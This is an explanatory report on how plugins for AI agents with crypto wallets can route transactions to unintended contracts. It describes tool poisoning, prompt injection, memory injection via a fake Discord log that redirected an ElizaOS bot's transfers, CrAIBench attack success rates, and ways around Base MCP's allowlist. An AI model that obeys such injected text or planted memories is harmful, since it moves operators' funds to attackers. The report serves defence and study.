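# Third-party plugins that lead AI agents to unintended smart contracts

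## How a plugin turns an agent's request into a contract call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes a request in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out through software tools. Developers now connect agents to crypto wallets, so that a user can simply type "deposit 100 USDC". An agent seldom contains code for every exchange and lending market, so it relies on plugins, which are third-party add-ons that give it new actions. A plugin can be code, written instructions or a remote service. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and whose funds it can reach, therefore depends on third-party developers for the address that receives the money or gets permission to take it.

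A plugin can get that detail wrong, or its author can falsify it. The transaction then calls or grants authority to a contract that the operator neither chose nor expected. A blockchain offers no way to reverse the transaction, whereas a bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent named Lobstar Wilde that accidentally sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

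### Contracts, calldata and approvals

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. A smart contract is a program stored at an address on that ledger, and it runs when a transaction calls it. It can hold funds and send them according to its code. Marino and Juels note that in most cases nobody, including the author, can change the code afterwards. On Ethereum and similar chains, the address is a 20-byte number, usually written as "0x" followed by forty characters. The address doesn't show who wrote the program or what it does.

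The *Transactions* page of Ethereum's documentation lists what a transaction contains. The "to" field holds the address that the transaction calls, and the "value" field holds any ether, Ethereum's own currency, sent with it. A data field holds the calldata. The first four bytes of calldata identify the function to run, and the function's arguments follow in 32-byte blocks, so an address has zeros in front of it to fill its block. Few people can read calldata, and the documentation uses the term "blind signing" for approving it anyway.

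USDC, a token backed by dollars, is itself a contract. A wallet with 5,000 USDC holds a private key, and the USDC contract records the 5,000 balance under the matching address. Before another contract can take those tokens, the owner has to grant a token approval, which lets another address (the spender) move up to a set amount of the owner's tokens. The token's contract records this permission. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), the standard interface for Ethereum tokens, defines the two functions involved. The owner calls "approve" with a spender and an amount. The spender can then call "transferFrom" repeatedly until it has used up the amount, with no further signature from the owner. A new approval for the same spender overwrites the old one, so the owner can cancel the permission by setting the amount to zero, but canceling does not bring back tokens already taken.

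An approval transaction calls the token's contract, and the spender's address appears only in the calldata. Someone who checks only which contract a USDC approval calls will see the familiar USDC address whether the spender is a reputable vault or a thief.

The network accepts a transaction only if the wallet has signed it with the account's private key. Validators, the computers that add new blocks to the chain, then include it in a block, which becomes final after some time. According to *Transactions*, only an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars could then change the block. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts a bad request to a weather service, which returns a wrong forecast, with a bad blockchain call, which can mean permanent loss. Web services also issue keys with a limited scope, whereas a private key gives control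 of the account to whoever has it.

USDC is a partial exception. Marino and Juels point out that stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate funds through their token contracts. An issuer that acts quickly might keep a thief from spending the tokens, but the original transaction is not reversed.

### From the user's sentence to the blockchain

A plugin can be a skill, an MCP server or a protocol adapter. A skill consists of written instructions for the model, often with scripts attached. For example, skills.sh's *Contract Addresses* supplies a list of addresses, with a last-verified date and a warning to the model never to invent one. An MCP server offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for this purpose. When the agent's software connects to the server, it requests a list of tools and adds their descriptions to the text the model reads. A protocol adapter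 is code, on or off the blockchain, that translates a general request such as "swap" into calls to one protocol's contracts. In *ERC-4626*, Santoro, t11s and colleagues (2021) proposed a common interface for vaults partly because every protocol was writing its own adapters, which they considered error-prone.

*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts blockchain agents by the kind of request they accept: a question, an instruction or a goal. The looser the request, the more addresses the software has to find. Morpho, for example, is a lending protocol on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase launched. One sample prompt in Base's *Morpho* is a request for the USDC vault with the best yield and a deposit of 100 USDC. It contains no address. A user might instead paste an address from a website or a chat, and that address could be for the wrong contract.

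With the looser request, the model gets a list of vaults from the plugin, ranks them by yield and picks one. The address now depends on both the plugin's list and the model's choice. A fake vault with an invented yield would rank high if it got onto the list.

Other plugins include the contract addresses in their own text. Base's *YO Protocol Plugin*, written for the yield service YO Protocol, contains a table of vaults and tokens from which the model assembles the calldata. A wrong entry in the table would go straight into the transaction. AgentKit, Coinbase's toolkit for giving agents wallet actions, instead has a vault deposit action with separate fields for the vault, token and receiver, according to Coinbase's documentation. The model fills in all three, and anything it has read earlier in the session can influence what it enters.

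Software called the transaction builder then turns a request such as "deposit 100 USDC in this vault" into unsigned calls. It may run on the user's machine or on a server that the plugin's author controls. In the exchange that Base's *Custom Plugins* describes for plugin developers, the model sends the builder the user's address and the details of the action, and the builder returns a target address, a value and calldata. A malicious or faulty builder can put any address in the target field or among the arguments, regardless of the model's request.

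The model then passes the calls to the wallet's software. Base's *Batched Contract Calls (EIP-5792)* instructs the model to pass the plugin's array "straight through". The model can also change an address while copying the calls, either by mistake or because of injected instructions. It also specifies the chain, and an address that belongs to a vault on one chain may belong to something else, or to nothing, on another.

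On Base, the user opens a link, reviews the calls and approves them; in some other systems, the agent signs by itself. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends confirmation prompts to keep a human in the loop. An honest wallet adds no address of its own, so this step is the last chance to catch a wrong one, either through limits the wallet enforces or because a person reads the screen. The signature covers the target and the calldata, so changing either one afterwards invalidates it. But the contract that receives the call can still call others, and some adapters on the blockchain accept the next contract's address as an argument, so a transaction with a legitimate target may still lead to a different contract.

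### The vault deposit example

Suppose a wallet holds 5,000 USDC and its owner, who is also the agent's operator, asks the agent to deposit 100 USDC in a lending vault, which pools deposits, lends them out and issues shares to depositors. The USDC contract counts in millionths (six decimals), so 100 USDC is 100,000,000 units and the whole balance is 5,000,000,000. The plugin returns two calls, an approval and a deposit. In the faulty version of this vault deposit example, which later cases use, two arguments of the approval differ from the intended ones.

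| Part of the call | Intended version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: target | USDC contract | USDC contract |
| Approval: spender | The vault | Another contract |
| Approval: amount | 100,000,000 units | Unlimited (2²⁵⁶ − 1 units) |
| Deposit: target | The vault | The vault |
| Deposit: amount | 100,000,000 units | 100,000,000 units |
| Deposit: receiver of the shares | The user's wallet | The user's wallet |

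In the intended version, the first call makes the USDC contract record that the vault may take 100 USDC. The second call runs the vault's deposit function, which collects the tokens with "transferFrom" and then credits shares to the user. The wallet ends up with 4,900 USDC and the shares, and the vault has no allowance left.

The user meant to commit 100 USDC, but the faulty approval names an unintended contract as spender and sets the amount to the largest number the field can hold. If the approval takes effect, that contract can take all 5,000 USDC in the wallet, and any that arrives later, until the owner resets the approval.

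The bad approval may not take effect, though. Santoro and colleagues require a vault's deposit function to fail when the user has not approved enough tokens to the vault itself. In the faulty version the approval went to somebody else, so the deposit fails unless the vault still has an older allowance. According to Base's guide, if one call in the wallet tool's batch fails, none go through. A failed deposit would therefore cancel the bad approval too, and the user would keep the 5,000 USDC, less at most a network fee.

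Not every wallet works that way. Ethereum's standard for batched calls allows a wallet to undo all the calls when one fails but doesn't require it. An application can make execution all-or-nothing by setting a flag. According to Base's reference, the wallet may run the calls one after another if the flag is off. The approval can then remain in effect even though the deposit failed. The user sees an error message and an unchanged balance, and may well conclude that nothing happened.

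An old allowance makes the problem harder to notice because the deposit succeeds and the shares arrive as expected, alongside a stray approval. Such allowances are ordinary. Coinbase's developer tutorial *Morpho Integration* walks through a nearly identical deposit of 100 USDC. It approves the correct vault for an unlimited amount as a one-time step, then sends the deposit as a separate transaction. A plugin could also redirect the deposit call to a contract that accepts any call and reports success, in which case the whole batch goes through.

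The Coinbase tutorial also shows that an unlimited amount is poor evidence of malice. A spender other than the vault does not prove malice either. YO Protocol routes deposits through a contract called the Gateway, and Base's plugin for YO instructs the model to approve the Gateway instead of the vault. A rule that the spender must be the vault would therefore block a correct YO deposit. A checker needs a record of which spenders belong to which protocol, from a source other than the plugin. This record can serve as an allowlist, a list of the only addresses, functions or hosts that a system may use.

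Transaction simulation helps with part of this by running a transaction against a copy of the blockchain's state to show its effects before signing. Morpho's command-line builder simulates by default, and Base tells the model not to submit a batch whose simulation has failed. That would catch the simple faulty version, where the vault has no allowance. But if an older allowance lets the deposit through, the simulation will succeed, and somebody has to check the list of new approvals as well as the success flag.

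### Malice, misconfiguration and injected text

The cause of the faulty approval matters a good deal for preventing another, although the blockchain would record it the same way in any case.

A malicious plugin names the wrong spender so that its author can take the tokens. If the address is in the plugin's text or code, a reviewer can find it. A remote builder is harder to review because its owner can have it return the correct vault during the review and a different spender a month later. The builder also receives the user's wallet address with each request, and balances on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so the owner can target only wallets with large balances.

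A misconfigured plugin contains an honest mistake by its author, and choosing the wrong chain is an easy one to make. Circle's *USDC Contract Addresses*, the issuer's official list, covers more than thirty blockchains, plus test networks where the tokens are worthless. YO's dollar vault has the same address on Base, Ethereum and Arbitrum, but the USDC contract has a different address on each, so a plugin can have the correct vault address and still use the USDC address from another chain.

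Addresses also go out of date. Base at first relied on a bridged form of USDC, called USDbC. Circle later announced native USDC on Base and a migration to it from USDbC. A plugin written before the change and never updated would still point to the older token. Magic, a wallet company, warns developers that individual Morpho vault addresses change as new vaults appear.

Plugins can also lack necessary checks. In *fix*, a correction submitted to AgentKit in February 2026, furkankoykiran describes a withdrawal action that assumed eighteen decimals for every token. It converted a request for 100 USDC into 10²⁰ units instead of 100,000,000, which is a trillion times too large. In a withdrawal, this is probably more of a nuisance than a danger, because the vault standard requires a vault to reject a withdrawal that it cannot pay in full. The ERC-20 standard sets no such limit on approvals, so the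 same error in an approval would grant an effectively unlimited allowance of 100 trillion USDC. If the spender were the correct vault, the owner would face no immediate risk of theft but would be exposed to any later flaw in the vault.

The remaining possibility is that a legitimate, correctly configured plugin receives bad instructions. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, such as a web page or a message, so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is called tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's name, description or output. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that merely connecting to a bad Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is risky because its tool descriptions enter the model's context before the model calls any of the tools. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the MCP blog (2026) treats risk as a property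 of the session, not of a single server.

In the vault deposit example, the deposit plugin might be flawless and still receive an attacker's address in its vault or spender field, because the model picked up that address elsewhere. In *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection*, x402warden demonstrated this attack against AgentKit's wallet actions on a test network, and Coinbase validated the finding.

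## Base MCP: plugins written as instructions to the model

Several of the plugins mentioned so far belong to Base MCP, a service that connects a user's crypto wallet to an AI assistant. Base launched it on 26 May 2026 for Claude, ChatGPT, the code editor Cursor and other software that supports the Model Context Protocol (The Block, *Coinbase-incubated Base blockchain rolls out MCP gateway to AI interfaces*, 2026). The wallet app behind it was called the Base App until September, when Coinbase restored the older name, Coinbase Wallet (Mondal, *Coinbase Wallet returns as Base App shifts to trading*, 2026). Coinbase now documents the service as Wallet MCP. An archived package named *base-mcp*, the subject of a security finding in 2025, is an older, separate tool.

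Agents handled little money at the time of the launch. Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network*, cited an estimate by the crypto firm Keyrock that agents' transactions had totaled $73 million over the past year, compared with $14.5 trillion for Visa.

Base MCP's server never has access to the wallet's private keys. It stores each transaction the agent proposes as a pending request, which the user reviews and signs in the wallet. Whether this protects the user from an unintended contract depends on how much the user can tell from the screen before signing.

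### Plugins as text files

A Base MCP plugin is a single text file of English instructions for the model. They cover which server to query or program to run to get a transaction for one protocol, and how to pass the result to the wallet. The MCP server itself offers only general tools for tasks such as reading balances, swapping tokens and submitting contract calls. Coinbase adds a skill because a model with only the tools might invent parameters, skip the approval step or call a tool without warning the user. The model reads the skill's main file, which has about 100 lines, when a session starts, and opens a plugin file only when a request requires it.

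Users can install the skill as a download or paste a prompt that makes the assistant fetch the files as it needs them. A downloaded plugin stays the same until the user replaces it, so an address in it can go out of date, but a fetched plugin can change between sessions without the user doing anything.

The plugins get their contract calls in different ways. Moonwell, a lending protocol, has a server that returns finished calls. The plugin for Aerodrome, an exchange, uses a Python library on the user's computer. That library normally signs and sends transactions with a private key stored there, so the plugin replaces its signing function with one that only captures the unsigned call. For YO, the model assembles the calls itself from the table in the plugin file. Bankr supplies a feed of newly launched tokens, and the purchase goes through Base MCP's swap tool.

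### Supplying 100 USDC through the Moonwell plugin

Base's *Moonwell Plugin* includes an example very close to the vault deposit example, in which a user asks to supply 100 USDC on Base.

The model first calls the get_wallets tool to find the user's address. It then gets the wallet's USDC balance from Moonwell's server to check that there is enough, and requests the transaction. The request contains the chain, the symbol "USDC", the amount and the user's address. Neither the request nor the plugin file contains a contract address, so the model cannot check the one in the response against the file.

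Moonwell's server returns three calls. The first approves a spender for the USDC, the second enters the lending market so that the deposit can serve as collateral for a loan, and the third makes the deposit. Each call has a label such as "approve" or "enter-market".

The model now passes the three calls to send_calls, the tool for submitting contract calls. Base lists only a target, a value and calldata as the fields of each call. The labels don't reach the wallet, so it can't compare them with the calldata. If a server labeled a call "moonwell-supply" and made it do something else, the model might well repeat the label to the user.

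send_calls returns a link and a request ID. Base's *Approval Mode* requires the model to show the link with the text "Approve Transaction". If the model is running in a command-line program such as Claude Code, it also opens the link in the user's browser. The user approves or rejects all three calls together.

Wallets commonly show simulated asset changes at this point, which are the predicted changes to the user's balances. Here, the wallet would send 100 USDC and receive mUSDC, Moonwell's receipt token. After approving the transaction, the user returns to the chat and confirms the approval. The model then calls get_request_status once with the request ID, and it may report success only if the tool confirms the transaction.

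The plugin's notes mention two ways an honest deposit can go wrong. First, Moonwell has two USDC markets on Base, a current one and a deprecated one for the older bridged token, and the model has to tell them apart by address or by a flag in the data. Second, Moonwell's deposit function can return an error code for certain failures without making the transaction fail. In the vault deposit example, a failed deposit also canceled the bad approval. That safeguard is missing when Moonwell returns an error code, because the batch still counts as successful and the approval stays in effect. Base therefore instructs the model to check the transaction's receipt afterwards.

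At launch, Base argued that its design helps against phishing and hijacked domains because the agent builds transactions locally and doesn't take them from a website. This fairly describes Aerodrome's plugin. Moonwell's plugin also spares users from fake web pages, but its calls come from Moonwell's server, and someone who took over that server or its domain could put any address in them.

### Who writes the plugins

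The first seven plugins were for Morpho, Moonwell, Uniswap, Avantis, Aerodrome, Virtuals and Bankr. Base still listed seven on 22 June 2026, but its *Overview* listed twenty on 12 July. Some of the new ones had little to do with lending or exchanges. Bitrefill sells gift cards, for example, and Printr helps users launch their own tokens.

Over the same summer, Base changed its description of who had written them.

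| Text | Who writes the plugins |
|---|---|
| Base's plugin list, 26 May 2026 | The Base team, in partnership with the protocols' teams |
| Base's disclaimer, 7 June 2026 | Base, "not by the third-party protocols they reference" |
| Base's plugin list, 12 July 2026 | The Base team, in partnership with the protocols' teams |
| Base's disclaimer, 27 July 2026 | "third parties, not Base" |

The model has to show the disclaimer word for word at the start of a session. The July version adds that Base doesn't "operate, endorse, or audit" the plugins, that transactions are irreversible and that users should always review them before approving.

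Base has accepted less responsibility for plugins since its July disclaimer, but it is not clear whether different people now write the original seven files. Base's plugin specification covers both files that Base maintains and files that partners submit to its public repository. In June, a user could reasonably have blamed Base for a wrong address in a plugin file. Since the disclaimer, a plugin's place on the list is no evidence that anyone at Base has checked its addresses. Even in June, Base wrote only the text of the Moonwell plugin, and Moonwell runs the server that returns the calls.

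Base's staff compare each submitted file with the specification. A separate skill helps them and plugin authors find departures from it, but no automatic validator runs. The specification requires a warning for each of six kinds of risk, including liquidation (the forced sale of a borrower's collateral), thin markets and third-party code on the user's machine. None of the six in Base's table of risk tags concerns the contracts that a plugin may call or approve. Contract addresses appear only among the optional notes, so whoever audits the plugin has to check them.

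By August, Base had also told the model to open a plugin only when the user names the platform. Someone who asks to "earn yield" should get a list of suitable plugins and choose one. This is sensible, because a plugin can no longer attract a user's deposit just by matching a vague request. But a user who names only a platform, such as Morpho, may still leave the choice of vault to the plugin and the model. Coinbase's guide for users still describes the older behavior, in which the assistant loads the relevant plugin automatically.

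### The allowlist and the ways around it

ChatGPT and Claude restrict which web services an agent can contact from an ordinary chat. Base MCP therefore has a tool called web_request that fetches data for the agent. An allowlist limits the tool to the servers of partner companies. Developers can also write custom plugins, whose servers usually aren't on the list.

A custom plugin can get its transactions from a web server that builds them, a command-line program, a software development kit (a code library for developers) or another MCP server. Only a plugin that uses a web server needs web_request, because a program or library runs on the user's machine and makes its own connections, and another MCP server has its own link to the assistant.

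Even a plugin with a web server can often avoid the web_request allowlist. Base's *Custom / Non-Native Plugins and the web_request Allowlist* instructs the model to prefer the assistant's own web tool when it has one, as Claude Code does. Base notes that this "avoids the allowlist entirely" and recommends it for its native plugins too. If the assistant has no such tool, the model can write a URL containing all the transaction details and ask the user to paste it back into the chat, because ChatGPT and Claude will fetch a URL that the user has pasted.

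The paste method technically complies with that security rule but provides little security. The platforms treat pasting as a sign that the user chose the address, when in this case the model wrote it and the user only copied it.

The allowlist still helps in an ordinary chat. If injected text led the model to fetch calldata from an unlisted server, web_request would block the request, and Base forbids the model to retry silently. But the list only restricts hosts. A listed server can return any target address, so Moonwell's place on the list doesn't restrict the wallet to Moonwell's contracts. Base's template for custom plugins also sends calls from an unlisted server to the same send_calls tool.

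ClaimRush's *Base MCP plugin* is a custom plugin from an outside developer. ClaimRush runs an automated test that catches differences between the routes in its plugin file and those its server offers. The test keeps the instructions accurate, but a server can offer all the right routes and still return a wrong address.

Plugins that run programs on the user's machine create a larger risk. Base's specification describes a local MCP server as "arbitrary code execution" and requires plugin authors to pin it to an exact version, because a plugin that always installs the latest version would let a partner send new code to every user without review. Yet the specification's own example for command-line programs uses the latest version of Morpho's program. The same reasoning surely applies, since an update could change the calls the program builds, and users would run it without Base having reviewed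 it.

### What approval stops

When the user must approve each transaction, an agent cannot spend money on its own, whatever goes wrong in the model or the plugin. A user who notices the wrong spender in the vault deposit example can reject the batch and lose nothing. A thief who wants the agent to make ten payments needs the user to approve ten times, unless one of the approvals grants a lasting allowance.

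Base MCP's design is also sound because approval happens in the wallet, which has the keys. Kraken, another exchange, requires approval for every order and withdrawal through its MCP server, but the server sends the request through a feature of the user's chat software and can't prompt the user if the software lacks that feature. With Base MCP, if a model ignores the skill and claims that an unapproved transaction has gone through, the money still hasn't moved.

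Coinbase currently requires approval for every action that moves funds, signs a message or calls a contract. This protection could change, because Base has left open the possibility of other modes and instructs the model to follow the tool's own description if a future tool skips approval.

### What the user can miss

Users can refuse a bad transaction only if they recognize it, and simulated asset changes are a poor way to spot one. An approval moves no tokens, so it doesn't appear in the balance changes. In the version of the vault deposit example with an old allowance, the user would see the same changes as with the intended transaction and would probably sign. The other contract could then take the remaining 4,900 USDC.

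A fake vault could pass the same test. Anyone can create a token and give it a convincing name, so a contract could take the 100 USDC and issue worthless shares in return. The simulation would correctly predict that the shares arrive, but the user would have to know whose contract issued them to recognize the fake.

Coinbase tells users to review all the calls in a batch. That helps only if users know which addresses to expect, and legitimate plugins can involve unfamiliar ones, as with YO's Gateway. Balancer, an exchange with a native plugin, needs two permissions before a swap on the newest version of its protocol. The first lets a shared contract called Permit2 take the user's tokens, and the second, recorded inside Permit2, lets Balancer's router use that permission. A cautious user who expected Balancer as the spender might reject a legitimate swap. After seeing unfamiliar spenders in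 a few legitimate swaps, the same user might stop worrying about them.

The model's explanation in the chat isn't an independent check, because it draws on the same server response and conversation as the transaction. Whatever corrupted the calls can corrupt the explanation too. A simulation can have the same weakness if it comes from the plugin. Morpho's tools return a simulation status along with the calls, and a dishonest builder could falsely report success. A simulation that the wallet runs itself is more trustworthy, though it still can't show the user who owns a contract.

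Some requests don't include a batch of calls for the user to inspect. The exchange o1.exchange offers swaps in which the user signs a message and the company's server then sends the transaction. Coinbase says the wallet displays the full message, but the signature can authorize a token transfer just as an ordinary approval can. Users need to read these messages as carefully as they would examine transactions.

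The approval link is another weakness. Base tells the model to label the link "Approve Transaction" rather than show its hostname, which gets users into the habit of clicking without seeing where a link leads. A malicious plugin could make the model show the same words with a link to a different page. Although that page couldn't sign for the wallet, it could imitate the wallet and ask for the user's recovery phrase. The user's main warning would be the URL in the browser's address bar.

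Coinbase considers Wallet MCP better suited to larger purchases when an agent pays for web services, because every payment needs an approval and a signature. Someone who reads the first request of the day closely might hardly read the twentieth.

### Trading without approving each order

Coinbase also offers a connection that doesn't require the user to sign each order. Riley (2026) reports in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* that Coinbase launched the service, Coinbase for Agents, on 11 June 2026. It connects an assistant to the user's exchange account, where Coinbase holds the assets and carries out the trades.

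In Coinbase's tests, ChatGPT created an order in one turn, while Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat. Confirmation also depends on the type of connection. Coinbase's official ChatGPT plugin displays a confirmation card for each order, but a custom connection from ChatGPT to the standard server does not.

Coinbase relies instead on limits that its servers enforce and the agent cannot change. Users can set a maximum for each order and another for all orders within 24 hours, and a limit of zero pauses the agent's orders. They can also confine the agent to a separate portfolio. At launch, Coinbase promised the spending limits "soon". Bulusu (2026) reported their arrival on 12 November in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*. Orders have no cap unless the user sets one, and some actions, such as closing a position, don't count toward the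 limits.

The agent also can't supply a contract address when it trades. It picks from the products that Coinbase lists, and it can't withdraw money except to make a payment of up to 5 USDC to a data provider from a curated catalog. Coinbase found that weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ETH-USD instead of ETH-USDC, and an agent influenced by injected text could make terrible trades. But if a user sets a daily limit of $100 on a portfolio of 5,000 USDC, a bad purchase would put roughly $100 into the wrong asset, which the user would still own.

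This is probably the safer arrangement for someone who only wants to buy and sell the major cryptocurrencies, provided that the limits are low and the agent has its own portfolio. It can't replace Wallet MCP for a Moonwell deposit, because Moonwell is a set of contracts outside the exchange. Coinbase also couldn't make Wallet MCP safe just by copying the dollar limits, because an unlimited token approval spends nothing when the user signs it, so a limit on spending alone wouldn't block it.

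## ElizaOS and AgentKit: plugins that sign what the model asks

Base MCP's plugins prepare transactions and leave the signature to the user. Many agents, such as a bot that trades overnight or one that answers strangers on X, run without a user present to approve transactions. ElizaOS and AgentKit are toolkits for building such agents. In both, a plugin can sign a transaction, or have a wallet service sign it, as soon as the model requests the action. The model never handles the private key, so it can't leak the key, but it can still request the wrong transaction.

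### How ElizaOS handles keys

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that chat on platforms such as Discord and X and can also trade cryptocurrency. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, uses ElizaOS as its test case for attacks on agents with wallets. The paper reports that ElizaOS bots managed more than $25 million in assets.

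*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) describes how ElizaOS processes a message. Components called providers first add information to the model's prompt, such as wallet balances, prices and earlier conversation. The model then picks an action, such as a token swap. Afterwards, components called evaluators update the agent's memory. The core framework can't trade, so developers add that ability with plugins from a registry of more than 90. Outsiders can see a wallet's transactions but not which plugins its agent has, so it is hard to say how many agents the following attacks could affect.

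The Ethereum plugin handles the wallet's private key, and the Discord plugin handles only the Discord login. To send ether (ETH), the model names the action and fills in the recipient and the amount. The Ethereum plugin then signs and sends the transaction. Patlan and colleagues tested this separation and found that it kept the keys from the model.

### A transfer request on X

The same researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account to post and answer replies, and gave it a wallet on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. One reply asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ETH to the writer's "other account", and it did. The researchers then requested a similar transfer on Ethereum's main network, and the agent sent them real ether.

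The Ethereum plugin had kept its key secret and produced a valid transaction, but nothing in the system checked whether a stranger on X was allowed to spend the operator's money.

Hiding the key is still worthwhile. A thief with the key can empty the wallet at any time without the agent, whereas someone who deceives the model can use only the actions that its plugins offer, and only until the operator switches the agent off. But if one of those actions sends any amount to any address, the attacker hardly needs the key. Even an unlimited token approval for a thief can have a valid signature. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agent payments, argues that asking what a signed object lets others do protects the wallet's owner.

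Patlan and colleagues next tried a defense that put text from X between markers and told the model to treat it as data, not as instructions. This stopped the original attack. But if the bot's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, no prompt-based defense on X blocked the malicious request, apparently because the model treated it as a continuation of the earlier transfer in its history.

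### One memory for every platform

The agent on X had a record of the owner's transfer because ElizaOS stores conversations from all users and platforms in one database. The memory survives restarts, and all plugins use it. This helps a group that votes on how to spend shared funds, for example, because the agent can remind members of past decisions. But Patlan and colleagues found that neither ElizaOS nor the model verifies where an entry came from.

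Memory injection exploits this gap by planting false entries that the agent later treats as its own history. In March 2025 the researchers posted a Discord message containing an invented exchange, in the format of ElizaOS's log, in which the agent agreed to send all transfers to one address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message.

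When the researchers then asked the bot on X to send 0.001 ETH to a different address, it sent the test ether to the address from the Discord message. The bot's reply included the substituted address, so an alert user could have noticed, but the transfer went through within half a minute and the bot never requested approval.

This attack is hard to catch by auditing plugins one at a time, because the Ethereum plugin contains no wrong address and the Discord plugin can't move money. Hostile tool descriptions can also carry an attack from one plugin to another, even without stored memory.

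An attacker who breaks into the database can also write to the agent's memory directly. Patlan and colleagues inserted an instruction to override the recipient of all future transfers. They then requested a legitimate transfer on a test network of Cosmos, another blockchain, and the tokens went to the attacker's address. This attack takes more skill than posting on Discord, but many operators keep their agents' memory with online storage services, where a stolen password might be enough.

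### CrAIBench

To measure the problem on a larger scale, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 166 blockchain tasks and 685 attack cases. The tasks cover basic operations such as transfers, trading, and voting or creating unique tokens (NFTs). In one, the agent must check the price of ether and place an order based on the recent trend. The matching attack invokes a "security policy" to make it buy a different token. The benchmark's software checks the resulting balances, orders and votes, so the scores don't depend on anyone's judgment of what the agent wrote.

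Patlan and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the multi-step tasks. They ran each model with three system prompts, which are standing instructions from the operator. The default prompt contained no specific warning, the secure prompt included a warning against instructions in memory and tool output, and the confirmation prompt required the model to ask the user before any financial transaction. All three prompts also used markers around retrieved text.

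| Model and system prompt | Tasks completed without an attack (of 78) | Prompt injection success | Memory injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 68 | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, secure | 71 | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 11 | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 74 | 0.8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, secure | 73 | 0.3% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 61 | 0.2% | 36% |

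Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted nearly all prompt injections but followed 55.1% of memory injections across all tasks and prompts. The benchmark puts the false entry straight into the model's memory, so this rate applies only to attackers who have already planted one there. Part of the gap may also come from the wrapper around the prompt injections, which announced an important message, whereas the false memories appeared under a neutral heading.

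The confirmation prompt reduced successful attacks on trading, but GPT-4o then finished only 11 of the 78 tasks, probably because it stopped to ask a question and the benchmark had nobody to answer it. The prompt is also only an instruction, and an attacker can plant a false memory that the user has already agreed. With the confirmation prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed 60% of memory injections on the voting and NFT tasks, compared with 31% with the secure prompt. Base MCP's approval step in the wallet doesn't have this weakness.

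In a later version of the study, published at the Financial Cryptography conference in 2026, Patlan and colleagues also tested three programs that detect prompt injection. The best, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the malicious memories. DataSentinel raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks and barely reduced the attacks. The researchers suspect that the detectors look for commands, whereas a false memory reads like a record of something the agent has already done.

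Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, worked much better than a defensive prompt. The team trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with memory injections added and 3,000 ordinary requests. They ran 121 attacks on 31 single-step tasks. The attacks succeeded 85.1% of the time against the original model, 55.4% with a defensive prompt and 1.7% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also completed slightly more tasks than the original when there was no attack.

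Successful attacks fell from 103 to two. However, the tasks were short, and the same team wrote the attacks for both training and testing. An attacker who targeted the fine-tuned model specifically might well find wording it had not learned to reject.

### What newer models have changed

All four models in the main experiment are now outdated, and plain prompt injection works much less often on their successors. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested agents running GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and other office settings. Only 0.2% of injected instructions succeeded, even with no added defense.

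The same study also tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacker's text imitates the punctuation that separates data fields, so that the model mistakes part of the text for trusted information. Up to 50% of these attacks succeeded. The only tested defense that stopped them all was the strict version of CaMeL, a system that controls in code how untrusted data may reach a tool. For a crypto agent, the equivalent would be a list of vaults with one wrong address, which contains no suspicious instruction for the model to refuse.

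In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) ran a small test of newer models that had a wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained an attack. Both ignored a fake invoice and a fake exchange pool. Opus also declined a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku reported trying to go along with both, but a safety filter in the agent software blocked it.

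Both models, however, proposed a deposit into a fake bridge they had found in poisoned documentation. (A bridge moves assets between blockchains.) The call looked just like a deposit into a real bridge. Ghosh had told the models they were on a test chain, which may have made them more careful than usual. The result therefore probably doesn't exaggerate the risk.

False memories remain a problem too. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) used documents that presented the attacker's instruction as a company rule, the kind of information the agent's memory tool was meant to save. The agent saved the false rule in all 2,520 runs, and none of the tested defenses prevented this. It later retrieved the rule in all 2,160 runs where it could still look up its memories. An agent may retrieve a rule without obeying it, but by then the attacker has planted the false memory, a step that CrAIBench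 assumed had already succeeded.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) found a similar weakness in personal assistants that read email. A single message could change an assistant's memory without the user noticing and affect the assistant's behavior in a later session. The attack worked at least some of the time on every model and agent framework in the study. Defenses made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it entirely.

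### Restricting plugins or defending the model

In Patlan and colleagues' view, developers can either limit what plugins do or keep all the functions and make the model better at rejecting attacks. They gave the example of a limited wallet plugin that receives funds and checks balances but can't send anything, which they considered impractical for people who want an agent to trade.

They also had reservations about milder restrictions. A fixed list of approved addresses would inconvenience users who often deal with new ones, and an attacker might edit the list. They thought manual confirmation defeats the purpose of automation and should be a last resort. They preferred to train models to understand their financial responsibilities, much as a professional auditor does.

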